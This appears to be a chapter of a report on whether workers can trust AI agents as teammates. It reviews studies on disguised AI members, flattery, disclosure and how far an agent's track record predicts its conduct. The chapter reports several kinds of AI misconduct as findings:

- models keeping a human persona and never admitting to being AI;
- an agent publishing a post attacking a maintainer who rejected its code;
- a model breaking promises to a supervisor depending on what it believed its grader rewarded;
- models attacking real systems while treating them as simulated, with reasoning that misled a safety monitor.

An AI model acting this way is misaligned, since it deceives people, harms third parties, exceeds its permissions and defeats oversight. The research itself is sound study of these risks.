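*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 905 people in 572 groups of three. Each group chatted by text for ten minutes to rank equipment for surviving a plane crash, debate a dilemma about a self-driving car or invent a film plot. Some groups included one or two disguised AI members, which were either supportive, encouraging people and looking for agreement, or contrarian, questioning and disagreeing. The researchers did not tell participants that any teammate might be artificial.

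People identified AI teammates as AI 31% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The AI's manner still affected the group. When a contrarian AI joined two people, it lowered their psychological safety by about two-thirds of a standard deviation compared with all-human groups. Psychological safety is people's sense that they can take risks and raise problems without being punished. Raters who did not know which groups contained AI also judged the discussions with a contrarian AI to be worse. A supportive AI improved the discussion but made no clear difference to psychological safety.

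However, in the survival task, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian AI, or with two supportive AIs, improved their own answers more than people in all-human groups did. A team that chose agents by how comfortable they were to talk to might therefore reject a useful one.

Yan and colleagues showed that developers can change how people in a group feel and talk by changing an AI's tone. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how well each person could spot the AI, and they conclude that disclosure alone is not enough. But they never told a group about its AI members beforehand, so their experiment did not test disclosure. They also did not measure trust, and their participants were strangers who spent ten minutes together rather than people with a working relationship.

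Flattery affects trust more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a language model. People trusted a model more when it took their side, and they were more willing to use it again. Yet its advice may have served them worse, since they also became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict.

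Flattery can also backfire. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that agreeing with users raised trust in a less friendly model but lowered it in a friendly one, which then seemed less authentic. Similarly, some of Team Agent's users disliked its praise. People may therefore notice when an agent flatters them clumsily, but a more restrained agent could still have been designed to be liked.

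### Four sources of manipulation

People who worry about manufactured trust may have different culprits in mind, and the remedy depends on which of them is responsible.

An agent could become manipulative by pursuing its goal, without anyone intending it. Suppose its developers train it to get code changes approved. If colleagues approve changes faster when the agent has been warm and helpful to them, training that rewards approvals will also reward warmth. The agent could acquire habits that make people check its work less, without planning to deceive anyone, and its developers might see only that approvals were rising.

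Makers also have commercial reasons to design for engagement. If people return to models that flatter them, a maker that adjusts its agent to please users may unintentionally build a flatterer. A friendly manner like Team Agent's is harmless in itself, but it becomes manipulative when a maker uses it to win more trust than the agent's work deserves.

An employer decides how staff first see the agent. If managers introduce it as a teammate with a name and a place on the organization chart, people are likely to interpret its behaviour as they would a person's. Staff might confide less in the same software if managers introduced it as a system that stores and analyses what people write. Managers may choose the friendlier description because it is simpler, or because they hope staff will tell a teammate things they would never tell management, and staff can't work out the reason from how the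 agent behaves.

An outsider who takes over a trusted agent also takes over its trust, because colleagues are already used to approving its requests. Someone who steals a person's account has to imitate that person, and a friend may notice that the messages sound odd, whereas someone who controls an agent can keep its voice and change only its goals. The agent's maker and the employer would then be victims too, and they might take as long as anyone else to notice.

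### Patient impostors and hostile agents in open source

Outsiders with no reputation can also build one. Volunteers maintain much open-source software in public and gradually give more responsibility to strangers whose contributions prove useful, much as the earned-trust view recommends. XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending improvements to its unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Other accounts, which now appear to have been fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work.

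Jia Tan became a co-maintainer of XZ Utils and, in early 2024, released versions with a hidden back door that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the back door in March 2024, before the new versions had spread widely.

Two years of useful work is normally a sign of good faith, because most impostors would not put in that much effort. The sign was misleading here because access to so many servers was worth more than the effort. In the formula, a large enough T makes even years of honest work worthwhile for an impostor. The complaints seemed to add several independent opinions but may all have come from one source, like the four endorsements that rested on Nadia's trial.

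The Jia Tan case shows that a patient impostor can succeed where people grant responsibility for good work. Nothing suggests that Jia Tan was an AI agent, and nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. But an agent that contributed to hundreds of projects at once could build many records of good work, perhaps with less effort than Jia Tan put into one.

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. The agent had offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had written up this task to give beginners practice. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that criticized him for prejudice, according to Willison's (2026) blog.

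In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to the agent's post rather than where they had read his account or the full discussion. His count is informal, but it suggests that an agent can influence what third parties believe about a person who stands in its way. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute with quotations Shambaugh never wrote, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers eventually decided that the improvement wasn't worth having.

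At first nobody knew whether a person had told the agent to write the post. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment, according to the follow-up post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. Shambaugh had argued that it made little difference whether a person gave the order, because the agent was willing to write the post either way and nobody could trace who was behind it. But the remedy depends on who or what prompted the attack. If a person ordered it, others need to be able to find that person. If the agent's general instructions led to it, anyone running an agent with similar instructions may have the same problem.

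### Whether workplaces are harder to deceive

Defenders of workplace agents can reply that offices lack most of what made these deceptions possible. Participants in the week-long experiment did not know they were writing to a machine, and MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous. An embedded agent usually has a named account and an administrator who can be found. Some products also label agents in the staff directory or log what they do. In a shared channel, several people see the same messages, so someone who notices the agent praising every idea can tell the others.

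A directory label also doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up a human persona, then asked them directly whether they were AI. None of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, ever admitted it, but an employer's label would still have identified them as AI.

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) offers some theoretical support for this reply. It models a contest between potential impostors and targets who decide how hard to look for them. If detection is moderately accurate, there may be very little imitation even when the stakes are high. The amount of imitation depends on how much the targets care about catching impostors, not on what the impostors want. Good logs may therefore deter few impostors if a team likes its agent and nobody reads the logs. The model also assumes that impostors choose whether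 to imitate, which fits an outsider planning an attack better than an agent that has picked up ingratiating habits in training.

Even people who read the logs may find nothing wrong. When Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, the filters correctly detected none of them, because the messages were friendly and supportive. An agent's kind messages to colleagues would look just as innocent. Jia Tan worked under a single name and left a long public record, but a slow login exposed the back door. The record mostly helped people work out afterwards what had happened.

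A label prevents people from mistaking an agent for a human, though how much this changes their trust is a separate question. People still can't tell from the label what the agent's makers trained it to pursue or who controls it today. Some conversations at work are also private, as Team Agent's direct messages were, so colleagues can't compare impressions of a message unless the recipient shares it.

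## Whether workers trust AI teammates as they trust human ones

Employers usually tell staff which of their colleagues are AI agents, and the four views make different predictions about how much people will trust those agents. Sceptics would expect people to feel less affect-based trust in an agent than in a human, even when they think the two are equally competent. On the earned-trust view, any gap should narrow as people gain experience with the agent. If trust is mostly conferred, the gap should depend on what other teammates think of the agent. If trust can be manufactured, people should trust an AI at least as much as a human when they don't know it is an AI, as they did when they texted with the disguised model that Gressel and colleagues tested.

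### Ratings of AI and human teammates

Some of the most direct comparisons date from 2024, before current AI agents joined workplace chats. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine being on a five-person team organizing an author's book tour when the team's data analyst left and was replaced. Everyone read the same profile of the replacement, except that for 59 of them it described a "data analyst AI agent". They then rated the newcomer and chose how the team should handle two situations, such as dividing up its tasks.

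Georganta and Ulfert's *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024) reports two experiments in which people did work together, using text chat to design a fitness app. One had 247 teams of two, and the other had 106 teams of three. Each member held information the others needed. The researchers told some teams that their software developer was an AI, although a participant played the part.

| Experiment | Cognition-based trust: AI / human | Affect-based trust: AI / human |
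|---|---|---|
| Imagined newcomer | 4.24 / 4.28 | 3.58 / 4.02 |
| Teams of two | 3.95 / 4.25 | 3.40 / 3.51 |
| Teams of three | 3.93 / 3.95 | 3.21 / 3.44 |

The scores are averages on a five-point scale. Only two of the six gaps are too large to attribute to chance, and they involve different kinds of trust. People who read about an AI newcomer expected less warmth from it but thought it just as competent and made much the same choices for the team. People who worked alone with a supposed AI had less confidence in its competence and reliability but about the same affect-based trust.

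The instructions may help explain the difference. In the team experiments, the researchers told everyone to stick to the facts and avoid emotions, and gave the developers extra practice in writing the way people would expect an AI to write. People probably feel little affection for a human who writes like a machine, so the human developers may have lost much of their usual advantage.

The people playing the AI also trusted their partners less (3.57, compared with 3.85 for developers in all-human pairs), even though they knew their partners were human. The AI label seems to have made the relationship less warm on both sides, so the lower ratings of the AI may partly reflect how well the pair got along rather than beliefs about machines.

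In teams of three, the gap in cognition-based trust almost disappeared. On the conferred-trust view, this may be because people felt reassured when they saw another human accept the AI. Georganta and Ulfert did not test this, and they suggest that people may have paid less attention to its being an AI. The gap in affect-based trust was wider than in teams of two, but there were fewer than half as many teams of three, so the gap could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest lack of warmth towards the AI.

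### How people act when they know an AI is deciding

People risk nothing when they rate AI, and what they say about it can differ from what they do. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI to a human only when they think the AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment. This preference was weaker when researchers measured behaviour instead of attitudes.

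In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five games online for money. Sometimes an early version of ChatGPT made the other player's decision, though a real person still received that player's winnings. In a version of the Trust Game, 74% of people entrusted money to a human, but only 62% did when they knew ChatGPT would decide how much to return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%.

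Players who could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved much as other players did towards a human, even though they expected many people to hand their decisions to ChatGPT. This fits the prediction that people trust a hidden AI about as much as a person, and suggests that disclosure caused the drop. People also handed slightly more decisions to ChatGPT when their partners would not find out (41% compared with 38%).

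Distrust explains only part of the drop. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may fear being cheated, or may just feel free to exploit a machine. The Stag Hunt separates these motives better, because a player whose partner cooperates earns most by cooperating too. Cooperation still fell there, from 76% to 70%, so some people must have doubted that ChatGPT would cooperate, although it always did in that game. People who kept their money in the Trust Game were sensible, because ChatGPT tended to return little.

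Nobody learned the result of one game before playing the next, so people could not revise their opinion of ChatGPT as they played. Those who had used it before the experiment reacted much like those who had not. This similarity is slight evidence against the earned-trust view, but asking a chatbot for help is different from depending on its decisions with money at stake.

Between March and June 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people at two British universities play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Without messages, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before each game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%.

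People who chatted before every round cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than others did with a human, although the difference was no longer clear by the last three games. Even then, there was no sign of the "machine penalty" that earlier studies had found. The experiment doesn't prove that conversation removed it, because no human pairs played without chatting. Human pairs also had only 40 seconds for each chat, while people talking to the AI had 120.

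People also seemed to play differently against the two kinds of partner. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of those facing a human copied their partner's previous move, while almost nobody facing the AI did. They estimate that 40% of those facing the AI always cooperated, compared with 15% of those facing a human. This difference may not reflect greater trust in the AI. The AI rarely cheated first, so most people had little reason to retaliate, and the data can't distinguish those who would have punished cheating from those who would have tolerated it.

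The two experiments suggest that in a single encounter, people are wary of a partner they know is an AI, but that they can cooperate with it well once they can talk to it and see how it behaves. The experiments used models from different generations, so better AI or people's greater familiarity with it may explain part of the difference. The newer experiment also wiped the AI's memory before each game, so people could learn how GPT-5.2 generally behaved but could not build a shared history with it.

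Conversation may also increase affect-based trust less than it increases cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which a reply that made people feel heard had less effect once they knew an AI had written it.

Disclosure can also harm the people who use AI. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague admitted using AI, even though the work was equally good. An engineer who openly relies on an agent might therefore lose some of the credibility she needs to vouch for it.

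### Calling an AI a teammate

Employers might hope to close the gap by describing an agent as a colleague. *Working With AI* (Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 2024 data from 217 people, who imagined a working day in recruiting or research. For 150 of them, the story included an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate. The rest read about a human assistant.

Calling the AI a teammate instead of a tool made no clear difference to how people saw it. Most people saw it as a tool whichever version of the story they read. On a scale from 1 for a tool to 100 for a teammate, the average rating was 28 among people who read the tool version and 31 among those who read the teammate version.

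The few who saw the AI as a teammate trusted it more and felt more team spirit. But people who already trust an AI may be more willing to call it a teammate, so this doesn't show that seeing it as one creates trust. The questionnaires also overlapped. One included the item "The AI and I together form a social unit", and another included "I have a good relationship with the AI".

This is limited evidence against the idea that a job title alone makes people trust an AI. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their teammate story left out emotion. A short text is also a weaker signal than a name and mailbox that people see every day. No one in the story vouched for the AI either, and a trusted teammate's opinion mattered most in the studies by Erengin and colleagues.

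### Asking AI before asking a colleague

Some people now ask AI questions they would once have asked a colleague. Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. All of them used AI at work at least a few times a week, and the researchers had excluded people who distrusted it. Each person read ten scenarios. In most, they had already used AI on the task, and in the rest they had worked without it. They then rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

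Having used AI lowered these ratings by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. The drops for looking up facts and for reassurance were small enough to be due to chance. Reassurance was what people most wanted from colleagues, whether or not they had used AI, which fits the sceptics' prediction that people will keep turning to each other for emotional support. But these ratings measure intentions in imagined situations, and they don't show whom people would ask first.

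Companies that sell workplace software paid for the most prominent surveys on whether workers trust AI teammates as they trust human ones. YouGov polled 1,068 Australian employees in the first half of 2026 for ELMO, which sells human-resources software. One in seven said they ask AI for work advice before a manager or colleague, 42% said they ask a person first, and 44% said it depends on the task, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is starting to outrank managers as workers' first stop for advice* (2026).

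*Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Adobe, which sells AI agents to businesses. In it, 68% of respondents said they would take an obvious question to an AI agent and only 4% to their manager. But Adobe surveyed only people who already used AI every week, just over 1,000 of them, and an obvious question is the kind that people are embarrassed to ask a manager.

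Human Resources Director presents the ELMO figure as the share of employees who "trust AI over colleagues", but the reasons people gave were mostly practical. Speed was the most common, at 57%, followed by convenience and better answers, both at 44%. Of these three, only better answers suggests cognition-based trust, and the survey results don't show whether people checked the answers before using them. Social reasons, such as not wanting to bother a colleague, were given by 28%.

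A person who asks an AI for help instead of a colleague avoids revealing to the colleague what they don't know, taking up the colleague's time and possibly owing a favour. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Zhai and Qu in which people who got help from AI felt more independent and less indebted, which led them to ask it for more help later. One participant in Chow and colleagues' own study said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less".

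An engineer avoids the vulnerability that relational trust involves when she asks an agent what an acronym means because she would be embarrassed to ask her manager. Even if an administrator can read the agent's log, the engineer hasn't knowingly accepted that risk. Telling the agent about a serious mistake, knowing that it could pass the news on, would be better evidence of trust.

Habits formed with private chatbots also may not carry over to an agent embedded in a shared channel, where everyone can see the question. Chow and colleagues found that people were more inclined, by 0.31 points, to involve a colleague after using AI in a shared workspace than after using it privately. Some explained that the colleague could already see the background and the effort they had made. An agent in a team channel might therefore replace fewer conversations between colleagues than a private chatbot does.

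### A field study that could settle the question

There is reasonable evidence of cognition-based trust in AI. People often rate an AI's competence about as highly as a human's, some prefer its answers, and they can cooperate with it when money is at stake. There is also some evidence of affect-based trust in an AI that people mistook for a human. But nobody has yet shown that workers come to care about a colleague they know is an AI, and confide in it, as they would with a human colleague. The experiments lasted a couple of hours at most. Qadri and colleagues studied real teams, but they interviewed each person only once and had no human newcomers for comparison.

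A better study would spend a year following teams that need an extra member. Researchers would randomly assign each team a new human colleague or a clearly labelled agent, and give both the same job, such as sorting bug reports. Among the teams with agents, they would also randomize whether a respected colleague who had tested the agent introduced it or an administrator simply switched it on. They would separately randomize whether the agent had a warm or plain manner, using the same model for both.

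With 64 teams in each group being compared, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between team averages. They would need 192 teams, 64 with a human newcomer and 128 with an agent, because each of the two later draws would split the agent teams into two groups of 64.

Every month, the researchers would ask people whom they had gone to for advice, whom they had told about a mistake and whom they had recommended to another team. With consent, they could compare the answers with message records. For a few weeks, they could also slow the agent's replies to the speed of a busy colleague and have people make all requests to it in the shared channel. If people kept confiding in it, convenience and privacy could not fully explain why.

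If people still confided only in the human newcomers after the agents had done good work all year, that would support the sceptics' prediction. The earned-trust view would gain support if the gap between agents and human newcomers closed fastest in teams whose agents had made the fewest mistakes. If a respected colleague's introduction mattered more than the agent's record even after several months, that would support the conferred-trust view. And if people confided more in warm agents than in plain ones that did equally good work, that would be evidence that trust in a known AI can be manufactured.

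## Whether an agent's past conduct predicts its future conduct

Under the earned-trust view, colleagues use an agent's record to predict what it will do next. How accurately they can predict this depends on the record's length and on whether the agent, the work and the circumstances stay the same.

### What fifty good jobs can show

Suppose an agent does 50 jobs for a team, and a colleague checks each one and finds no mistakes. The agent may still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, it would have slightly under a 5% chance of getting through 50 jobs without a mistake. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which says that n successes and no failures rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

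If the colleague wants a single estimate, he could begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n jobs, the expected chance that the next job goes well is then

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 51/52, or 98%. In the earlier example, he needed a chance above 90% before delegating a job that could take down the payment service, so this record would be enough.

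Now suppose the agent's maker replaces the model. Assume, purely for illustration, that the new model has an 80% chance of behaving like the old one and otherwise gets only half its jobs right. The expected success rate falls to 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 88%, and he should keep the risky job. A real successor might well be better than the old model, but he wouldn't know that from the old model's record. A longer record hardly helps:

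| Successes, with no failures | Expected success, same model | Expected success, model replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.1% | 88.5% |
| 500 | 99.8% | 89.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.98% | 89.98% |

On these assumptions, the estimate cannot exceed 90%, however good the old model's record is, because the remaining doubt is about whether that record applies to the new model.

The same formulas would work for a new employee. They assume that past jobs are a fair sample of future ones. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about checking agents, which is informative only to the extent that the work people checked is representative of the work that will recur. That condition is harder to meet for an agent than for a person.

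### Changes behind an unchanged name

An employee may get tired or lose interest, but she remains the same person, whereas AI companies routinely replace one model with another under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, so a customer could often request a particular one, but none let outsiders confirm that the system answering their requests was the one described in its published safety tests. A company can also change a model's standing instructions or safety filters, or route requests differently, without changing the model itself. Replicate, a service that hosts models, offers stronger proof by labeling each version with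 a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that nothing in it has changed.

There is some direct evidence that systems change unannounced. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a very short prompt every hour to 189 model services for over four months. They compared the probabilities each service gave for the first piece of text in its reply, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. The method works only where a service reports these probabilities. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether users would notice any difference.

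Users sometimes notice when an agent changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026, while the model names stayed the same. First, Anthropic reduced how long the agent reasoned by default, which it announced in the product. Then a bug made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Finally, a new instruction to write less lowered the quality of its code. Anthropic's tests and its own staff's use did not initially reproduce the problems that users reported, and Anthropic did not resolve all three until 20 April.

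An agent's conduct can also change while its model and instructions stay the same, because its memory grows. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant at a medical practice that stores notes about one diabetic patient and months later includes them in a reply to another. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and each note was harmless when stored.

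To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of agents' memories at different stages, then put the same questions to the model with each copy and with no memory. The share of answers that became unsafe because of memory tended to rise as memories accumulated, both in office assistants and in agents with access to a user's files and passwords. The researchers chose some questions because they were likely to cause trouble, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the change than of how often such failures happen at work.

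The change can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a test in which an agent's safety stayed stable as it accumulated experience, then collapsed at round 60. Someone who had judged it on its first 50 rounds would have had no warning. Long service may therefore be a reason to retest an embedded agent whose notes colleagues can edit.

### Different work and higher stakes

Even an agent that never changed could have a misleading record if its skills were as uneven as Team Agent's. Researchers call such skills "jagged".

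*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to explain why an average can hide a model's weak spots. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are standing on averages 6.8 metres. Users likewise run into weak spots more often than an average across spans would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span, but people would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests why an agent can keep surprising people even as it improves.

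People are not good at guessing where an AI system will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get another right. They collected almost 19,000 such judgements and used them to predict which questions people would trust a model with. Where mistakes had serious consequences, people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing only a few answers. Those models are now old, but people may still generalize from a few impressive answers. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that unpredictable failures also make AI systems harder to integrate into human social networks.

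The problem is worse for high-stakes work, because most records consist mainly of easy jobs. Suppose 45 of the agent's 50 jobs were small bug fixes and only five were changes to the payment service. If skill at fixing small bugs doesn't predict skill at changing the payment service, the colleague should count only the five. His estimate of the agent's chance of success on the next payment change is then 6/7, or 86%, which is too low to justify delegating it. Five successes are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

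A count of successes also treats every failure alike, whether the agent misformats a date or deletes a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) therefore measures the severity of failures separately. It also measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task and copes with small changes in conditions, and whether its confidence matches its results. It finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models.

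The kind of supervision matters too. V and colleagues compare a developer who reads an agent's fix before accepting it with one who lets the agent apply the same fix unreviewed. The second developer needs much better evidence about what happens when the agent is wrong, since nobody may notice a mistake until the software fails. This complicates the advice to let an agent prove itself as an adviser first, because its record may be clean partly because people corrected its suggestions.

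### When conduct depends on the perceived setting

In the Trust Game with a known end, even an engineer without a conscience runs the tests in the early rounds, so nobody can judge her character from her good conduct in those rounds. An agent could build an equally uninformative record without caring about its reputation. An automated grader scores a model's output during training, and the model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the two coincide, nobody can tell from its behaviour which it has learned.

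Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

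The copy that had learned that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so more training had made the model more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. These were not finished products, and the strength of the effect varied by task. But the experiment shows that a model can keep its promises in one setting and break them in another because of what it has learned about its grader, and a good record from the first setting would not reveal this.

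An agent's conduct may also depend on whether it believes a situation is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. One model eventually realized that the systems were real and stopped at once, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In all of the harmful runs, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake.

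It is less clear that the belief caused the conduct. In the most serious incident, the model kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence otherwise. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Another model identified its target as real but assumed it had permission, and it attacked much less often after researchers added clues that it lacked permission.

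In the exercises, the models had instructions to break into systems and lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Anthropic thinks such misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, but it had seen no sign of anything this severe in its tests before release. A firm that tries out an agent on dummy accounts may have a similar problem, because it learns only how the agent behaves with accounts that look like dummies. The trial could mislead the firm in either direction, since the agent may be unusually careful if it is trying to get a good grade, or unusually reckless if it thinks nothing is real.

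### Many copies with the same fault

When several teams use copies of one model, each copy can acquire its own good reputation. Suppose four teams each have an agent with a 5% chance of having a serious hidden fault. If the faults were independent, the chance that all four agents had one would be 1 in 160,000. But if any fault would come from the model they share, the chance would be 5%. In one of the incidents Anthropic assessed, four separate runs of the same model all attacked the same real target.

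One advantage of sharing a model is that evidence about one copy is also evidence about the others. If four teams had each properly checked 50 similar jobs and found no failures, they could combine their 200 results to rule out failure rates above about 1.5%. The records of four human employees could not be combined as easily. But the jobs may all have missed the same rare situation, such as a change of tax year, and then every copy could fail on the same day.

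Copies of a model are also poor at checking each other. If the same model writes payments code and reviews it, the reviewer may overlook whatever the author overlooked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that such agreement can be mistaken for reliability.

Using different agents helps, though less than one might hope. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write many versions of the same missile-defence program, using various models and three programming languages. They kept the 48 versions that passed all 200 preliminary tests and ran them on a million further cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

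Human programmers showed the same pattern in the 1986 experiment that this one repeated. Combining versions still reduced failures. A single version failed in about 387 of the million cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed in about 131.

Buying agents from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested models in simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. If this also holds for office work, teams may find it harder to get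 an independent second opinion as agents improve.

### When testing can replace acquaintance

People rely on acquaintance partly because they can't test each other thousands of times, but they can test an agent that often. A firm could give an agent 3,000 of last year's refund requests in an afternoon and compare its decisions with the correct ones. If the agent made no mistakes, the firm could rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. An employee who handled ten requests a day would need 300 working days to build the same record.

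Researchers can also replay an agent's decision and change one fact, which they can't do with an employee's. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents, changed the evidence in front of them, and found that doubts about permission made one of them hold back. Højmark and colleagues, using invented documents, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues, testing saved memories, also answered questions about agents that would be almost impossible to answer about a person.

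Logs give an unusually complete record of an agent's past conduct, but people can still miss incidents when they search them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 logs, missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered about 481 million logs and found no others as serious. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

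Test results can make up for not knowing an agent if the firm tests the same combination of model, instructions, memory and permissions that its staff will use. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers block each update until it passes their own tests, which would help keep the agent in use the same as the one tested. The tests must also include enough rare, high-stakes cases, and the agent must behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Refund requests come close to meeting these conditions because a firm has plenty of old ones, knows the right answers and can make a test look like normal work.

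Most colleagues could not run such tests themselves and would depend on results from the maker or their employer, so their trust would be partly conferred. Outside checks may be hard to obtain. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms of use that restrict comparative testing or could be read that way.

Testing helps least where people depend most on a colleague's discretion. A firm could test an agent in thousands of situations like the one in which Team Agent shared an unfinished poster, but someone would first have to decide the right answer in each. The right answer might depend on who made the poster, who was in the chat and what they had said to each other the week before.

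## Whether trusting an agent weakens the checking of its work

Even a well-tested agent makes mistakes, and someone has to notice them. If people check an agent less as they trust it more, they could end up checking least the agents with the widest access and the riskiest jobs. Research on human colleagues suggests that trust can have this effect, though teams also work badly without trust. The best-known experiment on AI agents also found weaker checking, but trust may not have been the cause.

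### Trust and checking between people

Close ties between firms help up to a point and then do harm, as Uzzi (1997) found in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*. Uzzi observed and interviewed people at work in 23 firms in New York's clothing trade. Firms with close ties saved time, reached agreements that suited both sides and adapted more easily. Past a threshold, though, they got too little information from outside their circle and became vulnerable to sudden shocks, such as the loss of a major partner. Uzzi's (1996) *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* reports a similar pattern in the survival of firms in the same industry.

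Uzzi's firms suffered from depending on too few partners, which is a different problem from careless checking. Langfred's 2004 study of self-managing teams is more relevant to oversight. It covered 71 teams of business students who worked together for four months and then filled out questionnaires about how they felt about each other. Members who trusted one another more also monitored one another less. Teams that combined little monitoring with a lot of individual autonomy performed worse, and in those teams members could easily miss each other's mistakes.

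An embedded agent that acts without being asked has a lot of autonomy, so a team that trusts it enough to stop checking its work could have the same problem. The evidence is limited because the teams were students, and answers given at the end may partly reflect how well the work had gone. In WashU's *Too much of a good thing*, a university article on the study, Langfred says "all teams need at least some level of monitoring", but he did not conclude that teams should avoid trust. *Trust in Work Teams*, a review of more than four decades of research, calls trust vital to working relationships, especially where people depend closely on each other.

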